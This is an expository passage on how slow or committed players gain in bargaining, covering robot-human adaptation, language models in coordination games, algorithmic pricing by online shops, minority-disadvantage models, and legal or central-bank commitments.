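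Players in the second role asked for more against their immediate interest in an average of 6.6 of the 30 rounds with a fixed partner, and 4.0 with changing partners. Teaching a partner whom one may never meet again mostly benefits others. Players in the first role, who had less to gain, did so in 4.7 and 5.0 rounds, which are not reliably different. With fixed partners, such demands also became rarer towards the end, when players had fewer rounds left to recover what they had given up.

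Terracol and Vaksmann kept 17 of the 20 fixed pairs for analysis. The first player ended up leading in six pairs and the second in another six, two pairs settled on the middle, and three did not settle. Second players who ended up leading had asked for more against their immediate interest in 26% of rounds, compared with 12% for those who ended up yielding. Firmness seems to have been rewarded among second players, but first players showed the opposite tendency. Those who ended up leading had insisted in 10% of rounds and those who ended up yielding in 19%, although with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. A player whose partner yields at once never needs to insist against immediate interest, so the rate of such insistence partly reflects how much resistance a player met.

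Terracol and Vaksmann conclude that more tenacious players can get the outcome they prefer and leave their partner worse off. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not assign tenacity at random. The experiments with programs are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the other side adapted.

### Robots that test their partner

A program that best-responds to past moves does not account for whether its partner can change. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed robots that estimate whether their partner can. In one example, a robot and a person carrying a table have to turn it either clockwise or anticlockwise. If they try to turn it in different directions, one of them has to switch.

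*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person's adaptability as a number from 0, where the person insists on the original direction, to 1, where the person almost surely switches to the robot's direction at the next step. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses the same model, which assumes that people consider only their last few interactions with the robot.

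The robot estimates this number by trying its own direction and observing whether the person switches. Suppose adaptability is the chance of switching at each step, and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its estimate of the chance of an immediate switch starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* refusals in a row, which is 1/5 after three refusals and 1/10 after eight. The robot keeps guiding the person towards the direction it rates as better until the estimate is low enough, and then it gives way.

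This robot may yield after only a few collisions, while a learner with a long memory may need hundreds. The robot also cannot easily distinguish a person who will never switch from one who would have switched at the next attempt, so a brief show of stubbornness could be enough to make it yield. A robot that gave way only after many refusals would be harder to fool, but it would also spend longer in a deadlock with people who will never switch.

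According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), teams performed significantly better with robots that kept to their direction until their estimates indicated that the person would not follow than with robots that only adapted to the person. People trusted both kinds about equally. The gain arose because many people adapted to the robot, so it often led even though it revised its estimates at every step.

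In these tasks, though, the robot and the person share a goal. If the robot's direction is better, a stubborn person gets their way and both end up with a worse result. The experiments show that people's willingness to adapt can decide who leads, but not that holding firm benefits the person who does it. In a price negotiation, a person would have a reason to fake stubbornness, and this kind of robot would be easy to exploit.

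### Language models

Language models choose their actions by predicting text, so they are not guaranteed to best-respond. Researchers have studied them in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Choosing one's own favourite corresponds to asking for more, and choosing the other player's favourite to asking for less. If both give way, they still choose different options, so the game resembles the two-demand game with *x* close to 0.

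In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older model that usually chose its own favourite option. A best-responder would have given way, but GPT-4 also kept choosing its own favourite and gave in only occasionally. It did badly with a partner that alternated between the options too, although people often solve this game by taking turns. When the researchers changed the payoffs, GPT-4 settled on whichever option it now preferred and still did not alternate. In these games, GPT-4 looked more like a player committed to its choice than one that adapts quickly to its partner.

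Later models differed widely in how well they coordinated. *FAIRGAME* (2025) compared four models over repeated rounds of the same game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the start and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended not to coordinate in the first round. By the end, GPT-4o had improved to moderate coordination, Mistral Large was still moderately uncoordinated, and Llama 3.1 was still largely uncoordinated.

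Letting agents talk did not reliably solve the problem. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), results in this game varied widely between models and between languages. Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without communication, especially when playing only once. The researchers ran fewer trials of this game than their full design called for because of the computing required, so small differences deserve little weight.

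Coordination scores are only indirect evidence about yielding. Two agents can coordinate perfectly because one always gives way or because they take turns, and they can fail because both hold out or both give way. A direct test would have the model's partner choose its own preferred option in every round and count the rounds until the model gives way. It should also vary the payoffs, since a model may yield out of a general tendency to be agreeable rather than because yielding raises its payoff.

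All of these models are now several generations old, and their results are mainly of historical interest. But the results do show that fast best-responding depends on the particular agent and how it is set up, and is not a general property of language models.

### Online shops and the price of allergy tablets

Evidence also comes from markets, where firms have much more at stake than a place in a ranking. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They identify the five shops only by letter. The last two columns show how much more each shop charged than shop A for identical products.

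| Shop | How often it can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price compared with A, all products | Price compared with A, products sold by all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | 37% | – | – |
| B | Within the hour | 9% | +7% | +16% |
| C | Once a day | 0.8% | +10% | +19% |
| D | Once a week | 2% | +28% | +36% |
| E | Once a week | 2.4% | +33% | +40% |

Shop C changed its prices between three and six in the morning, while D and E changed theirs just after midnight on Sunday. Prices at D and E then stayed the same for the rest of the week, whatever the other shops did.

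The fast shops reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A made 0.77 more changes to its own price for it than in weeks when D left the price alone (an increase of 13%), and B made 0.32 more (34%). Brown and MacKay compared the same product before and after D's weekly opportunity to change prices, which makes it less likely that a shift in demand across all the shops explains the result.

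Brown and MacKay explain the price gaps with a model in which a slow firm chooses a price that it cannot revise for a while. The rival can revise its own price sooner. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that the slow firm gives to the time after the rival's reply. The slow firm then maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_1(p_1, p_2) + \alpha\,\pi_1\bigl(p_1, R_2(p_1)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_1$ is its profit, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and $R_2(p_1)$ is the rival's best response. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary game in which both choose simultaneously. With $\alpha = 1$, the slow firm is a Stackelberg leader. Real differences in speed lie between the two, so a firm that is only somewhat slower than its rival becomes only partly a leader.

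In their example, each firm has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. The fast firm's best response is to charge half the sum of 1 and the slow firm's price.

| Weight on the time after the reply | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
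| 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.5625 |

As in the earlier example of price leadership, both firms gain at their customers' expense when the slow firm leads, but the fast firm gains more, here up to four and a half times as much.

The difference in speed can also last. If both firms were slow, one would give up as much as 21% of its profit to become fast, if $\alpha$ would then be 1/2. The other would then have no reason to catch up, because it would earn 1.08 by staying slow but only 1 if both were equally fast. In the model, one of two fast firms would even pay up to 8% of its profit to become slow again, although this would help its rival more than itself. A shop that reprices only once a week may therefore be doing so deliberately.

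Brown and MacKay observed prices but not the shops' costs or earnings, so they had to estimate the effect on profits by fitting a model of demand to average prices and market shares. The model implied that, compared with simultaneous price-setting, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, with especially large gains for the fast firms, and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4%. These figures depend on the assumption that the slow firms behave as they do in the model.

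Something other than slow adaptation may explain part of the price gaps. In the two-firm example, the slow firm's price can be at most 20% above the fast firm's, but D and E charged 28% and 33% more than A. A different pattern of demand could produce a larger gap, but D and E may also have customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay tested whether shipping and distribution costs were responsible by comparing packages that differed only in the number of tablets. This let them separate the part of the price that rises with quantity from the fixed part, which did not explain most of the differences between shops.

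Evidence from petrol stations fits the argument less well. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that in markets with two stations, pricing algorithms affected prices only when both stations had adopted them. If a difference in speed were enough to raise prices, they should have risen when only one station had adopted an algorithm. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations were either colluding or using algorithms that committed both of them to responding to each other.

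The second possibility depends on the difference between a firm's pricing rule and the prices it sets. A shop may change its prices every hour but revise the program that sets them only once a week. If only one firm has such a program, no rule does better than best-responding to the rival's price, and the outcome is the same as in the table. If both firms have one, best-responding is no longer the best rule for both, because a firm facing a program that always best-responds does better by fixing its price at 1.50 and becoming the leader.

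Two slow rules can also support each other. Suppose each firm's program charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices then settle at 1.50 and each firm earns 1.50, the highest equal profit they could get by colluding. If one firm cut its price to 1.20 while the other stayed at 1.50, it would earn 1.56. But the other program immediately lowers its price to 1.40, so the firm that cut its price earns only 1.44. Neither firm gains by undercutting, even though neither program contains an explicit punishment. This works only while both firms leave their programs unchanged. A firm that could rewrite its program before setting each price would go back to best-responding.

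Fixed pricing rules that respond to each other may settle at an unreasonable price or never settle at all. Brown and MacKay describe two sellers of a book about flies on Amazon. One program always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $50, that would take about 55 rounds.

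## Group size, memory and steadiness in bargaining conventions

When two groups of people bargain with each other, one group can be slow to adapt even though none of its members is slow to learn. Its members may rarely deal with the other group, or they may consult such a long record of past deals that a few unusual ones hardly change what they do. In either case, the groups may settle into a convention, which is a division that everyone expects and nobody gains by abandoning alone. The convention may favour the slow group.

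### Why a small group adapts faster

Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, modelled two groups, here called Blues and Greens, who play the Nash demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6. Everyone meets random partners from the whole population, sees which group each partner belongs to, and can claim different amounts from Blues and Greens. The groups have the same preferences and abilities, and nobody is prejudiced. Strategies spread within each group under the replicator dynamics.

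Suppose Greens make up 1% of the population. A Blue who handles Greens badly and loses 2 each time loses only 0.02 per encounter on average, because only 1 in 100 partners is Green. A Green who makes the same mistake with Blues loses 1.98 on average. Since strategies spread in proportion to their payoff advantage, Greens change how they treat Blues about 99 times as fast as Blues change how they treat Greens. Greens soon learn to claim 4 from Blues, because that claim always succeeds, and Blues then slowly learn to claim 6 from Greens.

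When the groups were equal in size, Bruner's simulations ended in an even split nearly 60% of the time, and each group got the 6 in half of the remaining cases. When Greens were 1% of the population, Blues got the 6 in about 62% of simulations and Greens in fewer than 7%. With these claims, a slow side that never moved would do about equally well, so a very small minority in effect faces a fixed majority. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after the Red King effect in models of symbiosis.

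Avoiding the other group does not remove the difference in speed. If Greens are 20% of the population and everyone mixes at random, Greens have 80% of their encounters with Blues, and Blues have 20% of theirs with Greens. If both groups avoid a fifth of these encounters, the figures fall to 64% and 16%, so Greens still have four times as much reason to adapt. Greens earn more on average, because they meet fewer Blues who claim 6 from them, but Bruner found that the unequal convention was just as likely to arise. By contrast, confusion about who belongs to which group can remove the disadvantage. With a minority of 25%, it disappeared once people misjudged a partner's group more than 5% of the time, and an even split became overwhelmingly likely.

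A minority can also benefit from adapting quickly. In the battle of the sexes, a minority of 5% got its preferred option in over 64% of Bruner's simulations. The minority settles on its preferred option first, just as the fast side settles on the larger demand in the two-demand game when *x* is close to 0.

Group size makes no difference under the best-response dynamic, in which the same fraction of each group revises its strategy in every period and picks whatever does best against current behaviour. Interactions with Greens have very little effect on a Blue's payoff, but a best-responder picks the better option however small the difference, so both groups adapt at the same pace. Bruner notes that this depends on equal fractions revising. If equal numbers revised instead, they would make up a larger share of the minority, which would again accommodate the majority quickly.

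### Learning one encounter at a time

The agents in O'Connor's simulation best-respond too, but they respond only to what they have personally met. The simulation works as follows:

1. The computer creates 10, 20 or 100 agents without any memories. Between 50% and 90% of them belong to the larger group.
2. In each round, two random agents meet and recognise each other's group.
3. An agent who has never met the other's group makes a random claim. Any other agent recalls the most recent claims by members of that group, up to a limit of between 2 and 20, and makes the claim that does best against them.
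4. Both agents add what they have just met to their memories.
5. The simulation ends when both groups always claim 5 from each other, or when one always makes the high claim and the other the low one.

Suppose that 2 of 20 agents belong to the minority. Each minority agent meets a majority agent about once in 11 rounds, while each majority agent meets a minority agent about once in 95. If agents remember ten encounters, a minority agent needs about 106 rounds to fill its memory of the other group, and a majority agent needs about 950. Every mixed encounter gives one agent from each group something new to respond to, so both groups get the same number of new observations. Bruner expected the effect to return in this case, and it does.

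When the possible claims were 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger group got the high claim more often as its share of the population grew, until it almost always did. O'Connor found no upper limit on the advantage of slowness here, unlike under the replicator dynamics. The results were similar when agents failed to best-respond a tenth of the time.

Which group gains depends on the claims. The table shows each claim's average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to make any of the three, as at the start of the simulation. The last column shows which group benefited from the difference in size.

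| Low and high claims | Low claim earns | Claim of 5 earns | High claim earns | Group that benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.50 | 3.33 | 1.83 | Majority |
| 4 and 6 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | Majority |
| 3 and 7 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Majority |
| 2 and 8 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 | Minority, slightly |
| 1 and 9 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | Minority, slightly |

The low claim earns more than the high one if it is above 2.5, and O'Connor's results reverse between values on either side of that threshold. When the low claim is below 2.5, a minority that learns quickly is more likely to learn to demand a lot. The advantage is small because most of these simulations end in an even split. The minority also had a slight advantage when agents could claim any whole number from 1 to 9.

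### Caution, suspicion and old norms

The minority's slight advantage disappears under fairly modest changes. O'Connor first made the agents risk-averse by giving them a utility of $3\ln(x+1)$ for a share of $x$, so that each further unit was worth less than the one before. With claims of 2, 5 and 8, the low claim then has an average utility of 3.30 against a random partner, compared with 2.20 for the high claim, although the high claim still brings in more of the resource on average. The minority now learns to claim little, and the majority benefits. The same happens with nine possible claims, where risk aversion lowers the best reply to a random partner from 5 to 3.

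If agents like risk, minority status is more likely to be an advantage. O'Connor cites a survey in which people with more assets were less risk-averse, and infers that minority status should hurt poor groups more than wealthy ones.

Suspicion of strangers also favours the majority. In another version, agents who had never met the other group made the high claim with some probability and otherwise chose at random. If this probability is a half and the claims are again 2, 5 and 8, a partner earns on average 2 by claiming 2, 1.67 by claiming 5 and 1.33 by claiming 8. Both groups are equally suspicious, but the minority meets this suspicion more often and learns to make the low claim sooner. With claims of 3, 5 and 7, 20 agents and a majority of 90%, the majority got the high claim in 20% of O'Connor's simulations when nobody was suspicious, and in about 85% when suspicion was strongest.

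Existing norms can have the same effect. O'Connor considers workplaces whose staff once came almost entirely from one social group, such as law firms before many women entered the profession. Newcomers may arrive from a society that already expects them to accept less. In the simulation, some majority agents made the high claim at their first mixed encounter and some minority agents made the low one. Everyone then best-responded to experience. Because the minority adapted fast, it settled into the norm it met, even with claims of 2, 5 and 8, where it would otherwise have had a slight advantage. A slower minority might have held out until the majority learned to accommodate it. Unequal treatment in one setting can therefore spread to another without anyone intending it.

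Hannah Rubin and O'Connor found a related effect when agents bargain only with fixed neighbours on a network. If 16 links connect 4 minority agents to 16 majority agents, minority agents average four partners in the other group and majority agents average one. Suppose each agent can claim 4, 5 or 6 and picks its first claim at random. For an agent with one partner, 6 is the best response a third of the time, because that is how often the partner claims 4. An agent with four partners must make the same claim to all of them, so 6 is best only about 6% of the time, while 4 is best about 75% of the time. The minority therefore starts out more cautious, even if both groups revise their claims equally often.

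### Steadiness from a longer record

In the models so far, the steady group has less experience of the other side, but a group can also be steadier because it has more. The economist Peyton Young analysed this case in 1993. In his model, as O'Connor describes it, members of two groups bargain by best-responding to a sample of past claims, and occasionally someone makes a claim by mistake. Young proved that the group with the larger samples gets more in the long run, because its members are "less likely to respond to mistakes by the other side, so they are steadier".

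Suppose groups A and B divide 10 units, can change their claims in steps of 0.5, and value each unit equally. A's members sample 30 past claims by B, and B's members sample 10 by A. By convention, A gets $x$ and B gets the rest.

If some members of B mistakenly claim one step more than usual, a member of A who sees $k$ of these claims in the sample has two options. Claiming $x$ succeeds in a share $1 - k/30$ of the sampled cases, while claiming $x - 0.5$ succeeds in all of them. Giving way becomes the better choice when

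$$k > 30 \times \frac{0.5}{x}$$

A member of B gives way after more than $10 \times 0.5/(10-x)$ similar mistakes by A. The table shows these thresholds before rounding to whole mistakes.

| What A gets | What B gets | Mistakes that move a member of A | Mistakes that move a member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |

At an even split, it takes a third as many mistakes to make members of B give way as it takes for members of A, so the convention tends to shift in A's favour. As A's share grows, conceding one step becomes a smaller loss for A and a larger one for B. A therefore gives way after fewer mistakes and B after more, until the two thresholds meet at 7.5.

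In general, if $u$ and $v$ are the two groups' utility functions and $s_A$ and $s_B$ their sample sizes, the stable division approaches the value of $x$ that maximises

$$u(x)^{s_A}\; v(10-x)^{s_B}$$

as the steps become finer. Economists call this a weighted Nash bargaining solution. With utilities equal to the shares themselves, A gets $10\,s_A/(s_A+s_B)$, which is 7.5 here. Only the ratio of the samples matters, so samples of 3,000 and 1,000 would also give 7.5. The theorem needs samples large enough that rounding to whole mistakes makes no difference, and 30 and 10 are really too small for that.

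In this formula, risk aversion has the same effect as a smaller sample. If both groups sample the same number of claims but B's utility is the square root of its share, B gets a third of the total, as it would with linear utility and half as many sampled claims.

Young also considered groups whose members sample different numbers of past claims. The member with the smallest sample determines the whole group's share. If one member of A samples only 5 past claims while the rest sample 30, A's share falls from 7.5 to 3.33. After a few mistakes by members of B, that member may bargain several times in a row and concede each time. Members of B find these concessions in the record and raise their claims against everyone in A.

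This result concerns the very long run. O'Connor found that when errors were reasonably rare, her simulated groups hardly ever left a convention once they reached it. Real groups may therefore keep the convention they happened to reach first for a very long time, even if Young's theorem favours another.

### Hearing about deals from others

Few real bargainers can consult a complete record of past deals, so *Bargaining and social structure* (Gallo, 2011) models buyers who learn about sellers' past claims from other buyers they know, and sellers who learn about buyers' past claims from other sellers they know. News arrives at random along each link, more often along stronger ones. The stable division is again a weighted Nash solution, but the weights now depend on the least connected member of each group.

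A group in which everyone has four contacts will therefore do better than one in which most members have ten and one member has a single weak link. A group with a fixed number of links would do best to spread them almost evenly. More contacts help here because they connect members of the same group, who share information about the other side, whereas in Rubin and O'Connor's network the minority's extra links were to people it had to bargain with.

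Gallo applied this to the Fulton fish market in New York, where buyers negotiated privately with sellers. Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. The difference emerged only after a few hours of trading. Prices also became more similar among Asian buyers as the day went on, but not among white buyers. Sociologists had found that Asian immigrants form very dense social networks, so Gallo suggests that news of prices spread faster among the Asian buyers.

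The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a general habit of charging some customers less. But sellers could also have learned during the morning which buyers were more likely to walk away. Findings about immigrant communities in general are also weak evidence about who talked to whom in one market.

Gallo also considered the case where buyers and sellers hear about deals through the same network. If everyone in it has the same number of equally strong links and the two sides are otherwise alike, the only stable division is an even split. The advantage comes from having better access to past deals than the other side, so a shared network removes it.

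### Two laboratory tests

 

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested whether a minority would lose out when experimenters created the groups. They had 112 people play a bargaining game repeatedly in 14 trials, with an average of eight people per trial. Members of the smaller groups ended up with less than members of the larger ones, a statistically significant difference that the researchers call suggestive.

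People in the same trial respond to each other, so the experiment provides closer to 14 independent observations than 112. A lower payoff for the minority could also have other explanations, for example that people in a small group feel weaker and ask for less from the start. If the cause is the cultural Red King effect, minority members should adjust their claims to the majority sooner than the majority adjusts to them.

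Gallo (2014), in *Communication networks in markets*, tested the network model with groups of six buyers. Each buyer kept the same position in one of four networks for 50 rounds and bargained with a computerized seller. Before each round, buyers saw a random sample of the claims the seller had made to their contacts.

| Network of six buyers | Number of links | Contacts of the least connected buyer | Claims that buyers settled on |
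|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four contacts | 12 | 4 | Highest |
| Circle | 6 | 2 | In between |
| Circle of four, plus two buyers with one contact each | 6 | 1 | Lowest |
| Star | 5 | 1 | Lowest |

The most telling comparison is between the two networks with six links, which carry the same total amount of news. Buyers claimed less in the one where two people had only one contact. Gallo also found that a buyer's own position made no difference to the outcome, as the model predicts. The seller was a computer, so the experiment is better evidence of how information affects people's claims than of how two groups of people would settle on a division.

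### Whether the models explain real inequality

*The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues that this literature gives the cultural Red King models no strong support as an account of discrimination, for example in academic collaborations. It considers three defences and finds each weak in its present form: that the models resemble real bargaining in structure, that evidence confirms them, and that they show how discrimination could arise.

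The lack of structural resemblance seems the most serious problem. Whether a minority gains or loses depends on the available claims, attitudes to risk and what people expect at their first encounter. Researchers would need to measure these before they could say whether group size helps or hurts a minority in a particular workplace. O'Connor replies to doubts about realism by showing that the effect persists under many changes to the model. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on one particular equation, but all the versions still assume that people learn separately about each group and choose what benefits them most.

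Pooling experience within each group could also weaken the effect. Every mixed encounter involves one person from each group, so the two groups have the same total number of such encounters. If members of each group told one another everything, the majority and the minority would learn about each other equally fast.

Bruner's claim is weaker than the one his critics attack. He argues that group size could cause some real cases of minority disadvantage, and explicitly does not claim that it causes most of them. The weaker claim still matters in practice, because it means that unequal terms don't prove prejudice and that removing prejudice may not be enough to end them. The two experiments add some support for the mechanisms, but neither shows how much real inequality they explain.

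### Bargaining with agents that keep longer records

An AI agent that bargains for a company could keep a record of every deal it has made, while the people it deals with remember only a few. By Young's mechanism, the agent may then be the steadier side. If people go by their last 10 deals and the agent samples 1,000, the formula gives the agent 9.90 out of 10. Real people would reject such terms if they had an alternative, so the figure is only a guide to which side would gain.

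If the agent pools its deals with thousands of customers and does not tell them apart, a single person could do little to change its behaviour by holding firm, because one customer's refusals barely affect the average. People can draw on a longer record of deals by sharing what they paid, and statutes and court precedents preserve experience that no individual remembers. In Young's and Gallo's models, the least informed person would still worsen everyone's terms, but an agent that recognises individuals could offer well-informed customers a better deal and the rest a worse one.

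A long record of past deals makes an agent steady only if the agent gives significant weight to the old ones. For example, an agent that stores ten years of deals but responds only to the last twenty deals will change its behavior as easily as a person who remembers only twenty.

An agent may also meet people far more often than each person meets agents, which puts it in the position of the minority in O'Connor's model. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deals a day and goes by the latest 1,000, while a person makes ten deals a year and goes by the latest ten. The agent will ignore a few odd claims that would sway the person. But if people in general start claiming more, the agent's whole sample will reflect this within a day, while the person's will take a year. To take a year as well, the agent would have to go by its latest 365,000 deals.

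## Whether law and institutions make humans the inflexible side

Parliaments often take years to change a statute, while a company can give an AI agent new instructions in an afternoon. If the agent adjusts to whatever rules are in force, laws might give people some of the advantages of being the slow party, even if people themselves adapt quickly.

Most laws are conditional rules. For example, a consumer law may require a trader to refund a buyer only if the trader hid a defect. Courts apply the law to each trader separately, while the law may stay the same for decades. In both respects it resembles the miser host's rule. Courts that follow precedent also apply old rules to new cases. Delegated mandates similarly fix an official's aim but leave daily decisions open.

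Suppose a seller's agent gains 4 per sale by hiding a fee, and courts make it pay 10 in half of all cases. The agent then loses an average of 1 per sale by hiding the fee, so an agent that adjusts to its results will stop, even if buyers do not resist it themselves.

### Negotiators who cannot concede

Schelling observed that a government negotiates from a firm position if a law limits what its representatives may accept and the other side can see this. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) developed the idea into an account of two-level games, in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would get enough support at home a win-set. A negotiator with a small win-set may get a larger share, but the two sides are also less likely to find an agreement that both can ratify.

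Suppose two governments divide 10, and the first needs its senate's approval. The smallest shares its 100 senators would accept range evenly from 2 to 8. A simple majority will then accept about 5 and a two-thirds majority about 6, but unanimous approval requires 8. If the other government needs at least 3, the first government's share can be from 5 to 7 under majority rule and from 6 to 7 under a two-thirds rule. Splitting the difference gives it 6 and 6.5 respectively. If the senate had to be unanimous, there would be no deal. There would also be no deal if both governments faced such a senate with a two-thirds rule, because they would need 12 between them.

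American negotiators used the two-thirds rule in the talks over the Panama Canal. As Putnam recounts, the secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter also warned the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger ratification.

Such a rule can make other countries reluctant to negotiate at all. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator makes a promise but cannot get it ratified. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, Congress failed to approve a change in customs valuation that American negotiators had agreed to. In 1974 it guaranteed a single yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, partly to reassure foreign governments. Congress thus gave up some of its inflexibility because the country was losing agreements over it.

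People inside an institution may also want it to yield to outside pressure. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany agreed to additional fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant, but Putnam reports that he privately favoured the policy and would have struggled to enact it without foreign pressure. American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy invited foreign negotiators to press the US government harder. Humphreys concludes that a negotiator benefits from divisions at home on issues where the two negotiators disagree, and from unity at home on issues where they agree.

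### Rules against discretion

A slow rule can also protect an institution from its own short-term incentives. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument about economic policy in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it for inflation in 1983. *Incorporating Rigidity in the Timing Structure of Macroeconomic Games* (Libich and Stehlik, 2007) uses the small game below. The public sets wages that suit either low or high inflation, and the central bank chooses the inflation rate. The table lists the bank's payoff first and the public's second.

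| | Public expects low inflation | Public expects high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank chooses low inflation** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Bank chooses high inflation** | ½, −1 | −½, 0 |

Whatever the public expects, the bank gets ½ more by choosing high inflation. The public knows this and expects high inflation, so the bank ends up with −½. If the public expected low inflation and the bank chose it, the bank would get 0 and the public would be no worse off. But a bank free to reconsider would then choose high inflation, because the surprise would briefly raise output.

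Libich and Stehlik ask how long the bank's choice must stay fixed to solve this problem. Suppose the public revises wages every year, the bank's inflation target stays fixed for *n* years, and both make their first choice at the same time. If the public starts out expecting high inflation, a low target gives the bank −1 in the first year and 0 in every later year. A high target gives it −½ every year. The low target gives the bank a higher total when *n* is above 2.

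If the public starts out expecting low inflation, a high target gives the bank ½ in the first year and −½ in each later year, a total of 1 − *n*/2. A low target gives the bank 0 every year, so the low target is again better when *n* is above 2. With these payoffs, a target fixed for three years is enough. Libich and Stehlik found that with some other payoffs, the bank needs to be only slightly slower than the public.

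The bank holds a position that is not a best response, like the leading seller who brings 1/2 to market. It would be tempted to abandon this position, but the law removes the opportunity. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act of 1989, for example, allowed the finance minister and the bank's governor to change the inflation target only by agreement and only on specified occasions, such as the appointment of a new governor. Although the target was slow to change, the bank could still change interest rates whenever it needed to.

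### How slow a side has to be

A conflict between two institutions can also resemble the two-demand game. In *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Interaction with Various Degrees of Commitment*, Hughes Hallett, Libich and Stehlík (2014) consider a government that has promised more spending than its taxes can pay for. The government can cut its promises, or the central bank can let inflation reduce their real value. Each would prefer the other to act, but if neither does, public debt keeps growing.

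Let the slow side revise its choice every $R$ periods and the fast side every $r$ periods, where $R$ is a multiple of $r$. Let the slow side get $W$ per period if it wins, $Y$ if it yields and $C$ in a collision. In the worst case, holding firm leads to a collision until the fast side's next move and to victory from then on. Hughes Hallett and colleagues' condition for the slow side to hold firm is that this is still better than yielding throughout:

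$$C\,r + W(R-r) > Y\,R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{R}{r} > \frac{W-C}{W-Y}$$

In the two-demand game, $W$ is 2, $Y$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, so holding firm is guaranteed to bring more than yielding only if the slow side moves less than half as often as the fast side. If the slow side is fixed for three years and its partner for one, holding firm brings at least 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 3 for yielding. If the slow side is fixed for only two years, holding firm brings 2 in the worst case, the same as yielding.

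The required difference in speed depends on the stakes. The table applies the formula to two sides that divide 10, where each side can make only a low or a high claim.

| Low and high claims | Gain from winning instead of yielding | How many times slower the slow side must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 2 | More than 3 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 | More than 1.75 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | More than 1.125 |

A partner that understands the situation gives way at the start, so there is no collision. If neither side is slow enough, either may win, or the outcome may switch back and forth. Hughes Hallett and colleagues even found cases in which the faster side's preferred outcome is an equilibrium and the slower side's is not.

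The slow side also has to be patient enough to accept the initial collision. If it values each period's payoff at $\delta$ times the previous period's, even a permanent commitment is worthwhile only when

$$\delta^{\,r} > \frac{Y-C}{W-C}$$

In the two-demand game the right-hand side is 1/2. Suppose a minister has a 60% chance of losing office within a year and cares only about results before then. The minister values a payoff a year away at 0.4 of the same payoff now, and so would yield to an opponent that revises once a year. If the opponent revises every month, the minister values a payoff one month away at about 0.93 of the same payoff now, and would hold firm. A very fast opponent therefore makes it easier for even an impatient government to commit.

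Don Brash, who governed the New Zealand central bank from 1988 to 2002, wrote an account of such a conflict for Hughes Hallett and colleagues. In early 1990, he and the finance minister signed an agreement to reduce inflation from above 5% to between 0 and 2% by the end of 1992. In mid-1990, the government faced a likely election defeat and introduced an expansionary budget. Brash made clear that meeting the target now required tighter monetary conditions, and conditions then tightened. A newspaper observed that parties could no longer buy elections, because the bank would make voters pay through their mortgages. In 1996, a finance minister from the other major party asked Brash whether planned tax cuts would force the bank to tighten again. Brash is not a neutral witness, but the politicians he describes did start to consider how the bank would respond.

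The mechanism is weaker in a currency union, where the central bank sets one interest rate for all members. A small country that overspends bears only part of the resulting rise in that rate. Hughes Hallett and colleagues show that if enough of the union free-rides this way, even a perfectly patient bank with a permanently fixed target cannot discipline the free-riders. Frean and Abraham's hosts failed for a similar reason when they responded only to the average help their symbionts gave.

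### The cost of changing course

In these models, each side's speed is fixed in advance. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) instead lets two sides change their plans as often as they like before a deadline. Each change has a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. In the paper's main example, a firm considers entering a market, and the firm already there can prepare to fight it. The table gives the existing firm's payoff first.

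| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing firm fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Existing firm does not fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

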